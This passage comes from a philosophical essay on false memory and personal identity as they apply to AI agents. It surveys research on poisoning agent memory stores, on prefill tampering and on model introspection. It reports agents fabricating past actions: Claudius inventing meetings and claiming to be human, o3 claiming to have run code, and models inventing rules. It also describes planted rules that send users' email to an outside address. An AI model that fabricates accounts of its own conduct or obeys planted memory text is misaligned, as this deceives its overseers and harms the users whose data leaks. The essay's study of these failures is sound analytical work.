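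Mackenzie and Poltera disagree more deeply with Schechtman about the articulation constraint. Schechtman describes a man who is hostile to his brother without being aware of it. She thinks this hostility is less a part of his identity than the feelings he can explain. Mackenzie and Poltera think it may be central to who he is, even if he never notices it. They accuse Schechtman of confusing identity with autonomy, which is the ability to reflect on one's motives and govern oneself accordingly. On their view, the hostility is still the man's own even though he is not autonomous with respect to it.

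Mackenzie and Poltera also think that she expects too much unity. When Saks was most ill, nothing connected one moment to the next, and even in better periods her story had gaps and conflicts. They would let such a story count, as long as it gives the person a sense of acting for her own reasons and of having a past and a future. This seems right about people, but it creates a problem with false memories. An invented episode may stand out in a tightly connected story because it does not fit. The more loosely the parts are connected, the more we have to rely on comparison with outside facts to exclude false episodes.

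### Whose life should the story fit?

That comparison raises the opposite objection, that the reality constraint assumes the answer it is supposed to help provide. To check the king's story of Waterloo, his courtiers have to decide whose movements to look up. If they look up the general's, the story may turn out to be true in every detail. They find the dinner party only if they look up the Prince Regent's, and they do that because they already take the king to be the same person as the Regent.

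Schechtman raises this difficulty herself and answers that people share a way of telling who is who by tracing human beings. Passports, bank accounts, degrees and criminal convictions all follow the human body, and children learn early on to think of themselves as living one human life. The king may therefore mistakenly believe that the human being in the bed was on the battlefield, or he may be identifying himself with a different human being and breaking a rule that everybody else relies on.

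This reply avoids the circle, since witnesses can trace a human being from London to Windsor without asking what he remembers. But it uses the body to settle identity, where the memory criterion used memory. Schechtman more or less accepts this. She says that identifying with one's past in memory cannot by itself show whether a person now is numerically the same as a person then, and that a court may prosecute her for a crime in her human past whether or not she remembers it. On her view memory has a different role. Someone who did not feel answerable for the past of one human being, or concerned about that human being's future, could not live as a person among other people.

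Rau (2016), in *The Author, Not the Tale*, argues that narrative theories also take the narrator for granted, because they do not explain the processes that let people tell stories about themselves. He calls this the authorship problem. Since people rebuild much of what they remember about their lives, he concludes that the self is the brain system that makes memories, rather than something made out of them, and that it lasts only as long as the brain that supports it. On this view, a false memory is a faulty product of the system and does not change which system it is, just as a newspaper that prints a false report is still the same newspaper. Rau treats the self as a separate topic from personal identity, so his account does not give a new criterion of identity, but he too avoids relying on memories to hold a person together.

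Schechtman thinks the practice of telling who is who by tracing bodies has deep roots in human biology. But she limits her claim about it to the world as it is now, and says we cannot know how technology might develop.

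## How an AI system comes to hold a false record of its past

An AI agent is a language model, a program that continues a text, that can also use tools such as a mailbox or a web browser and work through many steps towards a goal. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay the same while it works, so they hold no record of what it did. Some software keeps notes of its past work and consults them later. If an agent reports on Tuesday what it did on Monday, either the software has put a record of Monday into the model's input or the model has made the report up.

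An agent's past can be in any of three places:

- The transcript is the running text of the current session, with the user's messages, the model's replies, and each use of a tool and its result. The model reads it directly, but it has a maximum length, and an agent usually starts a new session without the old one.
- The memory store is a database outside the weights. Software saves notes there, and later fetches some of them and places them in the model's input.
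- The activity log is a list, which ordinary software keeps, of the tools the agent used, when, and with what result. The model does not write it and may never read it.

Suppose that on Monday Priya asks an office agent to draft an email to the caterer cancelling Thursday's lunch. The agent does so and saves a note: "Drafted email to caterer cancelling Thursday's lunch. Priya to approve." She never approves it. Monday's transcript contains her request and the draft, and the log shows one use of the drafting tool and none of the sending tool. When a colleague asks on Wednesday whether lunch is going ahead, the agent has a new transcript and depends on the note.

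A record is only a piece of text, so it can be false whether or not anything seems to a language model to have happened. The case of HF, the retired businessman, is different because it did seem to him that soldiers had taken him to the Kremlin.

### One note's way through a memory store

In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), Lin, Hao and colleagues divide the handling of a stored memory into six phases: writing it, storing it, retrieving it, acting on it, sharing it, and forgetting it or restoring an earlier state. Errors can enter at nearly every step between writing a memory and using it to answer a question.

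Memory systems differ in what they store. MemoryOS, described in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), saves each user message and the agent's answer in full. Other systems use a language model to pick out what seems important and reword it before saving it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MemPoison* that these systems typically break a conversation into separate facts and discard whatever looks unimportant. They might discard the fact that Priya's approval was missing.

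Summarising brings a similar risk. If a model shortens the week's notes to "Cancelled Thursday's lunch" when the cancellation was only drafted, the record is false, though nobody intended to deceive anyone. Lin and colleagues warn that a properly authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a fresh one. The agent sometimes recorded the claim more confidently than the user had expressed it. When the researchers edited those notes, the agent relied on the claim less, so its reliance depended partly on the wording.

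The system then has to file the note so that it can find it again. MemoryOS sorts exchanges into groups by topic and keeps a summary of each group. It scores how well an exchange *p* fits a group with summary *s* by the formula

sim(*p*, *s*) = λ · cos(E(*p*), E(*s*)) + (1 − λ) · f(*p*, *s*).

E turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The second term, f, is the number of keywords the texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and balances the cosine against f. Suppose Monday's exchange has the keywords "lunch", "Thursday", "caterer" and "cancellation", and the group's summary has "lunch", "Thursday", "caterer" and "menu". They share three keywords out of five, so f is 0.6. If the cosine is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the score is 0.7, and the exchange joins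 the group if the threshold is below 0.7.

On Wednesday, MemoryOS makes a similar comparison with the colleague's question. It picks the groups closest to the question, then the closest exchanges within those groups, and adds recent exchanges and stored information about the user. It puts all this into the model's input with the question.

The score doesn't depend on whether the email went out or on who wrote it. "Cancelled Thursday's lunch" and "Did not cancel Thursday's lunch" share a topic and almost all their words, so they would probably score about the same. True notes can also mislead if the system retrieves only some of them. If Priya wrote on Tuesday that she wanted to keep the lunch, and the system retrieves Monday's note without Tuesday's, the agent may report that the cancellation is still waiting for her.

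| Step | What happens to Monday's note | How a falsehood could enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | The agent saves "drafted, Priya to approve" | The model invents an event, or an outside document supplies one |
| Summarising | A model shortens the week's notes | "Drafted" becomes "cancelled", or a name drops out |
| Filing | Software places the note under lunches | Someone has planted another note on the same topic |
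| Fetching | The question brings back the closest notes | The correction stays behind, or another person's note comes back |
| Placing in the input | Software puts the notes beside the question | A missing label makes a colleague's act look like the agent's |

Ordinary software faults can spoil a record too. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) describes a fault in his own experiments that kept only the title of any rule an agent saved. With the fault repaired, GPT-5.1 later acted on the stored rule in all 10 runs. When Leong put the fault back on the same day, the model acted on the rule in none. A log of tool use would still have shown a save, because the agent had used the saving tool, but the store held almost nothing for it to recall.

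### Conversations and visits that never took place

The best-known case of an AI agent inventing its own past comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment. For about a month, Anthropic and the AI evaluation company Andon Labs had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the messaging service Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's input.

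On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

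Claudius then seems to have used the date, April 1, to explain its confusion. Its internal notes recorded a meeting at which the security team supposedly told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic says no such meeting took place. Claudius gave the employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic later called the episode a "strange identity crisis" in which the agent claimed to be human. The visit and the meeting matter more for false memory than the blazer does, because the promise to deliver an order in a blazer is a false claim about the future. The visit to Evergreen Terrace is a false claim about a past act that Claudius reported as its own, so it has the form on which Locke based identity. As far as Anthropic knows, nobody planted the claim, and it matches nothing that anyone did. It is a fabricated record,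 like the memory the woman on the train had of locking a door she had left open.

Claudius described the visit in messages to employees, but it recorded the meeting in its own notes, which it kept to consult later. An agent that read the note a week afterwards would have found the meeting recorded in the same place as its cash balance. The note also contained a false explanation for Claudius's earlier false claims. Claudius stopped claiming to be a person after producing that explanation, so its return to normal work is no evidence that its records had become accurate.

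Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, which is a single case involving a model now several generations old. It also admits that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For example, Claudius had instructions that it was using email when it was really using Slack. That might explain some confusion about how it was talking to people, but it hardly explains the false record of a signing ceremony.

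A model can falsely claim to have done something even without a month of work or a memory store. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code on a computer it did not have. Such a claim immediately becomes part of the transcript, so when the user asks a follow-up question, the model's input contains both the claim and the record of the tools it really used. The transcript accurately records what the model wrote, even though the claim is false. A summariser might well keep the claimed action and omit that it was only something the model wrote.

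Leong measured a related kind of invention in 2026. He removed the tool that agents used to read their stored notes, leaving them only a list of the notes' titles. Two of the nine freely downloadable models he tested made up a plausible rule about where to send email and followed it, instead of stopping or reporting that the rule was missing. Each of the two made up exactly the same rule in all 40 runs.

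Doctors would call this a provoked confabulation, since the agent needed an answer and had none, whereas Claudius's visit to Evergreen Terrace is closer to the stories that HF volunteered. The 40 runs are weaker evidence than 40 independent results would be, because Leong set the models to choose the most likely continuation every time, so identical inputs should give nearly identical results. The models also invented the content of a rule rather than a past action. But an agent that presents a rule it has not read as the one in its notes is making a false claim about its own records.

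### Planted orders and planted pasts

Other false records come from outside. Most of the recent research on them is about security, and much of it concerns notes that are not really about the past. Consider two notes in the store of an agent that pays a firm's bills:

- "Always pay Harlow's invoices on the day they arrive."
- "Last month I paid Harlow's invoices on the day they arrived, and the accounts balanced."

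Suppose a stranger planted both notes, and the payments described in the second never took place. Either note might lead the agent to pay Harlow early. The first is an order, which may be unauthorized but cannot be a false report. The second is a false report of the agent's own conduct, and only that kind of note resembles a false memory.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) comes closest to the second kind. Srivastava and He tested DataInterpreter, an agent in the MetaGPT software framework that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse data. When the agent completes a task successfully, it saves the request and its solution, which it later uses as an example for similar tasks. They gave it 110 such records. A hundred described sensible methods, such as counting duplicate rows before deleting them. The other ten described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check on the data and recording that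 the data had passed, and carried labels like "validated" and "safe".

When then asked 12 ordinary questions, the system fetched 48 records, counting repeats, and 23 of these (47.9%) were copies of the ten bad ones. Those ten made up only 9% of the store, so the system fetched them about five times as often as it would have by picking records at random.

Srivastava and He call the other hundred records "benign", which is accurate for security, but as memories they are as false as the ten. The researchers wrote all 110 by hand, and the agent had completed none of the tasks. Every record it fetched therefore described a success it had never had, and about half of those records also contained bad advice.

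Each record consists of a request and a response, without the words "I did this", and the same text could appear in a manual. The records count as claims about the past because they are in a database that the agent's designers reserved for its successes. A true sentence about how to delete duplicate rows can therefore become a false record if someone puts it in that database.

Srivastava and He write that the agent goes on to adopt the shortcuts, but they report only which records the system fetched, not how often it then skipped a check. Their sample is also small, and they assumed that the attacker knew which documents the agent would read.

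An agent that imitates a planted record can end up with a true record based on a false one. Suppose it skips a check because the planted record shows it doing so successfully before, and the system judges the new task a success as well. The system then saves a record of the new task, which is true because the agent really did skip the check. Similarly, a man who wrongly believes that he always orders the fish may order it for that reason, and then have a genuine memory of ordering fish. Deleting the planted record would not remove the records derived from it. Lin and colleagues report a study by Shang and colleagues in which agents learned new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the agents' lost performance. Removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

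### How often a planted record takes effect

In *InjecMEM*, Tian and colleagues tried to plant a command in each agent's memory through a single hostile exchange, without access to its memory store. The command was meant to make the agent give an answer of their choosing when other users later asked about the same topic. They measured separately how often the system retrieved the planted exchange and how often the agent then gave the chosen answer.

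MemoryOS fetched the planted exchange for 46.5% of the questions on the topic, and the agent gave the chosen answer in 76.6% of those cases, for an overall rate of 35.6%. On another memory system, MemGPT, the figures were 37.2% and 48.6%, or 18.1% overall. The planted exchange also became harder to find as other conversations accumulated. MemoryOS fetched it for about 61% of first questions on the topic, but for only about 35% over the first fifty.

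An agent could be compromised in this way without having any false memories. MemoryOS saves exchanges as they occur, and here it accurately recorded that someone sent the agent a hostile message and the agent replied. The record is harmful because the model treats words in it as an order.

Wang and colleagues tested three memory systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, that select and reword what they save, which makes it harder to plant a text. In each trial they tried to add one text to a store of 2,000 ordinary notes, used by agents that answered personal, medical and financial questions. Between 91% and 100% of the planted texts got into the store in usable form. When a later question contained a certain phrase, the planted text was the first result 79–98% of the time, and the agent's answer followed it 77–95% of the time. When they ran the agent on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude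 Opus 4.6, its answer followed the planted text 82–95% of the time.

Two older methods did much worse on the same three systems, with success rates between 0 and 31%. The rewording often dropped or split what the attackers had written. A summariser that loses Priya's approval will sometimes also lose a stranger's lie, but it does not distinguish between the two. Getting a text into the store was also easier than getting it retrieved. Texts with nothing added to aid retrieval entered the three stores 87–100% of the time, but the systems never returned one as the first result for the test questions.

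Wang and colleagues count a success whenever the answer follows the planted text, whether that text is an order or a false claim about the past. The measure therefore does not show which of the two an agent is more likely to accept.

| Study | What the researchers planted | Memory system | How often the system fetched it | How often the answer followed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Srivastava and He | Invented past successes | MetaGPT's DataInterpreter | 47.9% of all records fetched | Not reported |
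| Tian and colleagues | A command | MemoryOS | 46.5% of questions | 35.6% of questions |
| Tian and colleagues | A command | MemGPT | 37.2% of questions | 18.1% of questions |
| Wang and colleagues | A text tied to a phrase | A-Mem, LangMem, Mem0 | 79–98% of questions, as first result | 77–95% of questions |

The first row counts records and the others count questions, so the rows are not a ranking. The last row includes only questions that contained the chosen phrase.

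### Storing a record without acting on it

An agent's behaviour is a poor guide to what it has stored, as Leong showed by scoring the two separately. He tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using simulated tools. In the first of four sessions, the agent read a document containing a false company rule that copies of all outgoing email should go to an outside address. It could not access that conversation in later sessions. In the fourth, a user asked it to review its stored policies and draft a progress report.

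Seven of the models sent an email to the outside address in at least 90% of their runs, and another eleven did so in some runs. Most of these eighteen had stored the address in every run. GPT-5.4 also stored it in all 40 of its runs but never sent anything there.

The first test gave the agents little occasion to use the planted rule, though it was in the store. Leong found that GPT-5.4 sent no email to anyone because the user had asked only for a draft and supplied nothing to put in it, not because it refused to follow the rule. In 39 of the 40 runs, its final message mentioned the outside address as a rule that applied. When Leong supplied the content and asked it to send the report, it used the outside address in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also sent nothing to that address in 40 runs each, used it in 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

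The activity log can mislead in the opposite direction. GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash used the saving tool in 24 of their 30 combined runs. Counting those uses would suggest that the agents had stored the rule, but the address was not in the store after any of the runs.

Finding the address in an agent's memory store does not by itself show that the agent holds a false record. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 stored the address in 7 of their 30 combined runs, each time as part of a security warning. The same document had left a false rule in one agent's store and something closer to an accurate memory of reading a suspicious document in another's.

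Removing an agent's access to its notes did not always remove the rule either. In a separate test of other models, Leong took away the tool for looking up notes but left the original document within reach. Mistral Large 3 went back to the document, worked out the rule again and sent the email in 39 of 40 runs, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so in 22 and GLM-5 in 13. In human terms, the agents relearned the rule, just as the man who had forgotten planting a fig tree relearned it from his friend. Whether an agent remembers or relearns the rule matters more to philosophers of memory than to the person whose email is sent, because it goes to a stranger either way.

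Leong's planted rule is an order, like most of the texts in these studies, so his results do not show how agents treat false records of things they never did. But they do show that a false record can stay in an agent's memory store for a long time without any visible effect. Similarly, a king who falsely remembers being at Waterloo may not mention it for years if nobody brings up the war.

### Records of what somebody else did

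A record can also describe a real deed but credit it to the wrong agent. In *Project Vend*, Andon Labs deliberately posed as wholesalers without telling Claudius. Any note Claudius kept of a wholesaler's reply would have reported a real message but named the wrong sender. Claudius could not have noticed the mistake, because it was already there when the message arrived. Shoemaker's man at the mirror is in the same situation when he takes his twin's red face for his own and later remembers it that way.

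In that case Claudius was wrong about someone else's identity. Records that credit an agent with another's actions matter more for the memory criterion, and they are easy to imagine in a shared memory store. Wang and colleagues describe workplace assistants that serve everyone in a Slack channel and build up a single memory of it. Suppose Omar promises a customer a refund in such a channel, and the system saves "promised the customer a refund" without Omar's name. If the software later lists this among the assistant's own actions, the assistant may tell the customer that it made the promise. A wrong speaker label in the transcript could cause the same error even before the transcript is summarised.

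A system can also mix up its users. Lin and colleagues report experiments in which Mudgal and colleagues kept simulated users' entries in one pool, and the system sometimes answered one user with another's entries. Dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner, or checking the owner of every retrieved entry could each prevent this. All three require the system to have recorded the owner correctly, so they would not help with Omar's promise if the entry no longer included his name.

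Agents can also inherit records from other agents. MetaGPT keeps its store in a shared location, so each new run of DataInterpreter starts with the successes of earlier runs and treats them as its own. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the runs are all the same agent. The case is clearer when the model changes. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which Das and colleagues gave agents harmful goals and found that the agents could leave those goals in a store for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

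Suppose one agent writes in one of these files, "I told the client I would finish the transfer tonight," and a second agent reads it. The second agent made no such promise, just as Jane never decided to ring her mother when the surgeons copied Paul's memory of deciding to ring his. Jane and Paul have different mothers, but the two agents have the same client, files and job, so the "I" fits the second agent well enough. It could look for the promise in the activity log, but if both agents use one email account, the log will show only that the account sent the message.

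## Whether an AI system can tell that a record is not its own

An agent that finds a promise in a shared file may have an activity log to check. It is less clear whether the language model itself, when its input presents some text as its own earlier words or actions, has any information about where the text came from beyond the text itself.

Software labels each part of a conversation as the user's or the model's, and anyone who controls the software can put any text under the model's label. Developers call this inserted text a prefill. They often use it in testing, for example by writing the first words of a reply and letting the model continue.

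A model could detect a prefill, or any other false record, in three ways:

- It could notice that the text is out of character. For this it needs only the text and the habits it learned in training.
- It could detect a mismatch with its own earlier internal activity. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text, and the software keeps some of the results for the rest of the session. They might show that the model was about to say something else.
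- It could know what it did in an earlier session. For this it needs something that lasts after the session ends.

### Putting a word in the model's mouth

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) is the main study of the second ability. Anthropic first announced it on 29 October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1.

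He gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

Lindsey then tried to change the model's answer by changing its earlier activations. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for a hundred other words. He added this pattern to the activations on the sentence about the painting, before the point where "bread" appeared as the answer. Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as intended more often, and made up a reason why it had come to mind. In one example the reason was plausible and the model gave it confidently. In another, it began to explain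 "bread", found its own explanation bizarre, and backed down. (Lindsey did not count such retreats as disowning the word.)

He repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and included several controls:

- Adding the pattern for a random other word did not have the same effect, so interference alone does not explain the result.
- Adding the right pattern later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, did not have a similar effect either.
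- He also checked whether the model could still repeat the sentence, in case the pattern had overwritten what it read.

Lindsey gives the rates only in charts. He compares models by the largest fall in disowning at any strength and in any layer of the network, which shows each model at its most susceptible. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the largest falls, but many other models also had smaller ones. In Opus 4.1 the effect was strongest in layers slightly more than halfway through.

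In a related experiment, Lindsey told the models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. None of the released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey concluded that models have some access to their internal states but still usually fail.

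### An implanted intention

When Opus 4.1 accepts "bread" as its own choice, it resembles the people in the mall experiments who came to remember an invented shopping trip. An outsider has changed something inside it, and it claims a past it did not have and adds details of its own. The claim also fails the causal condition, because it came from Lindsey's pattern and not from an earlier decision to say "bread".

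A person's decision to say something and his later memory of deciding are separate states, though, so a hypnotist could give him the memory without the decision. In the model, the same activations on the sentence seem to help determine what it says next and later to serve as its record of what it was about to say. Lindsey took his patterns from moments when the model was about to talk about the word, so if the "bread" pattern had been present when the model was free to answer, it might have said "bread" unprompted. It is therefore hard to say whether he implanted a memory of an intention or retroactively implanted the intention itself.

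Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if the report depends on that state by an internal route. A model that reads its own strange replies and infers that somebody has manipulated it is not introspecting by this standard, just as the man who learns of his forgotten quarrel from a diary does not remember it. Lindsey does not claim that the models experience anything, so his results do not show whether "bread" ever *seemed* to the model to be its own word.

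### Does the model only check whether the word fits?

A sceptic could say that the model only checks whether "bread" fits what came before it. Lindsey's guess about the mechanism is similar, namely that some part of the network estimates how likely the reply was, given the earlier activations. The model could do this by recomputing from the text what it would have said, or by using what it computed at the time. The injection experiment favours the second explanation, since the model's answer changed even though the text stayed the same.

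It is not conclusive, however. The pattern may have made the model process the sentence as if it were partly about bread, which would make "bread" a natural reply. The model could still repeat the sentence correctly, just as someone can repeat a remark word for word but misunderstand it.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, May 2026) took this further with Llama-3.1-70B, an older model that anyone can download. The researchers gave it open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sometimes wrote the first words of its reply themselves, such as "Haggis is". They then had the model report whether someone else had written this opening, called a prefill. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably worked, it gave a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone had. Haggis is a good answer to the request, so the model was not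 just checking whether the reply answered the question. The researchers found that the model tends to settle on a topic before it writes its first word, and haggis was presumably not the food it had settled on.

They then replaced the stored results for the request with those from "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five subjects and to 0.16 for the other. In the opposite test, where the model had chosen its own topic, replacing the stored results made it wrongly report a prefill for all eight subjects. The swap worked even when they made it just before the model gave its verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when asked.

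Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored results as the model's intention. But the swap also replaced the model's only internal record of what the user had asked. If that record now indicates a request for haggis, the model could reject a reply about pizza simply because it doesn't match the request. The swap shows that the model's verdict depends on stored activity, but not that this activity represents an intention rather than the user's question.

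Most other criticism concerns the experiment with injected thoughts. In a comment on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a reader suggested that an injection might push the model towards any reply that lets it mention the concept. The reader compared this to winning a bet by making a fictional character claim to see an aardvark. The character has to say "yes" first, even though nobody has seen an aardvark. The reader did not think Lindsey was obviously wrong, and called for more work. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that openly available models do not pass a proper test, and asks whether injections also make them more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated factual questions. One researcher replied in the comments that their team injects concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation and stops injecting them before the model answers.

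Lindsey had tested Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. A general tendency to say "yes" would not explain the "bread" result either, because the pattern for a random word did not have the same effect.

Attempts to repeat the injected-thought results on other models gave mixed results in 2026:

- In February, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost never reported concepts injected into earlier text. Its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.
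- In March, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the detection result in large open models. The models could often tell that something had happened but not what it was, and made up common, concrete concepts instead.
- In May, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reproduced Lindsey's result in Llama models but not in Qwen-2.5. Where models could tell an injection from no injection, they could not reliably distinguish different kinds of interference.

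These results suggest that some models have a general detector for unusual activity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) argues that detecting an anomaly in one's own activity can be introspection, provided that the report depends on the activity by an internal route. That may be right, but such detection would not help much with a false record. An agent needs to know whether it made the promise in its notes, and a detector that signals only that something is odd could be responding to the client, the transfer or the grammar.

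### Turns that somebody else wrote

Lindsey's prefills were single words unrelated to the sentence. In practice, it matters more whether models notice when somebody has written whole replies for them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted reasoning or answers as if the model had written them, and asked it whether the text was its own.

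When the inserted text argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign in 9–35% of cases, depending on where it appeared. It never identified its own text as foreign. When questioned in the most helpful way, it identified 95% of the inserted reasoning, but warning models in advance about prefills also led to more false alarms.

Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as not its own. In one example, a false earlier turn showed it choosing blockbuster games. When the user asked for a final answer, it chose indie games and did not mention the earlier choice. This is weak evidence that it recognised the tampering. A man who finds a diary entry praising a film he dislikes may disagree with it without suspecting that somebody else wrote it.

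The same researchers also tested longer and more realistic records:

| What the researchers replaced | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A series of seriously harmful actions | Claude Opus 4.5 | It disowned 88%, but the researchers had no such transcripts of its own for comparison |
| Turns in a programming task | Claude Opus 4.6 | It disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work |
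| Single turns in ordinary conversations | Claude Opus 4.6 | Given an original and a replacement, it would rate the replacement more suspicious about 80% of the time |

Much of an AI system's ability to tell that a record is not its own depends on superficial clues. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim programming work as their own when it had succeeded. Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and removing these tags changed how often it disowned a turn. Claude models were more likely to identify inserted reasoning as not their own when it was rewritten in another model's style, and models had more difficulty identifying text that imitated their own style.

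Models also rarely mention a replaced turn unless asked about it. When the researchers only asked them to continue a conversation containing one, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only models that ever remarked on it, and they seldom did. An agent that reads false notes during ordinary work is in much the same position, since nobody asks it whether the notes are its own.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (also June 2026), Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim put Lindsey's question to ten open models. They used prefills to get the models to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, then asked whether they had meant to give those answers. On average, the models claimed 25.3% of the replies as intended. But the researchers had written only the opening words of each reply and the models had written the rest, so a model that claimed the whole reply was partly right.

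When the models disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety or their rules about refusing. After the researchers disabled the part of the models' activity that produces refusals, the models disowned prefilled replies hardly more often than natural ones. They seem to have been judging whether they *should* have given the reply. That test would catch a planted record of helping a burglar, but not one of paying Harlow's invoices early.

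The wording of the question also mattered. Qwen3-14B described only 12.7% of the prefilled replies as intended, but when the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with its response, it almost always answered no. Together, these answers imply that it produced the replies by accident and that nobody else was involved, which is wrong because the replies were prefilled.

### Recognising one's own writing

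A model might also recognise its own text by its style. Lindsey reports that in 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found some ability to do this, while Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability. *Know Thyself?* (October 2025) asked models whether they had written various samples, and most did worse than its 90% baseline. They rarely said that a text was theirs. When asked which of ten models had written a sample, they did little better than chance.

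Models' internal behaviour does change, however, when they read their own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models read answers to the same 20 questions and measured how widely each model spread its predictions about the next word. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than any other model's. This effect was almost absent in the smallest models they tried and largest in those with about 70 billion parameters. The effect and the spoken verdicts about haggis came from different mechanisms, so a model may react differently to its own text and still be unable to say that it wrote it.

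*AwarenessBench* (September 2026), a set of tests, calls self-recognition "amnesic authorship attribution". A model continues a short passage and later has to distinguish its own continuation from a human's. It does this from regularities in the text rather than from a memory of writing it. Someone who recognises his own handwriting on a notebook page he doesn't remember is doing something similar.

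Even with perfect recognition of style, an AI system could establish only who wrote a record, not whether the events in it happened. Claudius wrote the note about its imaginary meeting with Anthropic's security team, so a test of authorship would correctly attribute the note to Claudius but would not reveal that the meeting never happened. An agent may also fail to recognise its own true note about something it did if a summariser has reworded it.

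### What survives the end of a session

None of these experiments tests whether a model knows what it did in an earlier session. Software normally discards a model's activations when a session ends, so by Wednesday the agent that drafted Priya's cancellation depends on written records. If someone has altered all those records consistently, nothing inside the model preserves their original content.

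The full transcript would give the agent more evidence than a note. If the same model rereads Monday's conversation, it computes much the same activations as before, and could check whether it would have been inclined to give those replies. But this check can't establish whether it gave them. An identical copy of the model that had never dealt with Priya would get the same result, and so would the original if a stranger had inserted exactly the reply it would have written. The model might also wrongly disown a real reply, because software often picks a model's words partly at random, so it may have said something it was unlikely to say.

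A developer could save an agent's activations from Monday and restore them on Wednesday, giving the agent a record of Monday's work that had not passed through a written report. But anyone who could edit the saved activations could do what Lindsey did with "bread", and the agent might then claim words it never chose and explain why it had chosen them.

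## What the memory criterion implies for false AI records

An AI agent looks after a firm's databases. On 10 March a manager asks it what happened to the customer table. The software searches the agent's memory store and places one note in the model's input: "I deleted the customer table on 3 March." The note could have got there in at least six ways.

- The true note: the agent deleted the table on 3 March and wrote the note straight afterwards.
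- The invented note: the agent deleted nothing but wrote the note anyway.
- The copied note: another agent deleted the table and wrote the note in its own store, and software later copied it into this one.
- The planted note: an outsider got the note into the store, and nobody deleted anything.
- The reworded note: the agent deleted the table and wrote "Deleted the customer table on 3 March, as Dana asked". An operator later changed this to the present wording.
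- The restored note: the agent deleted the table and wrote the note, a disk fault destroyed it, and an engineer put it back from a backup.

The model reads the same eight words in every case. Two of the four conditions for genuine memory need adapting to apply to a model. Nobody knows whether anything *seems* to a model to have happened, so condition 1 can require only that the agent treat the note as a record of its own past. For condition 4, an agent's nearest equivalent to awareness of the event is the database tool's reply, "table deleted", which the model read after it entered the transcript on 3 March.

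The table applies the conditions and Parfit's three versions of the causal requirement. It assumes that whatever runs with this store on 10 March is the same agent that used it on 3 March, which some philosophers deny.

| Note | (1) Treats it as its own past? | (2) Matches an event? | (3) Own deed? | (4) Suitable chain? | Narrow: normal cause | Wide: reliable cause | Widest: any cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
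| True | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if notes can carry memories | Accepts, if note-taking is normal | Accepts, if its notes are reliable | Accepts |
| Invented | Yes | No | No | No | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Copied | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed | Accepts, if the copying is reliable | Accepts |
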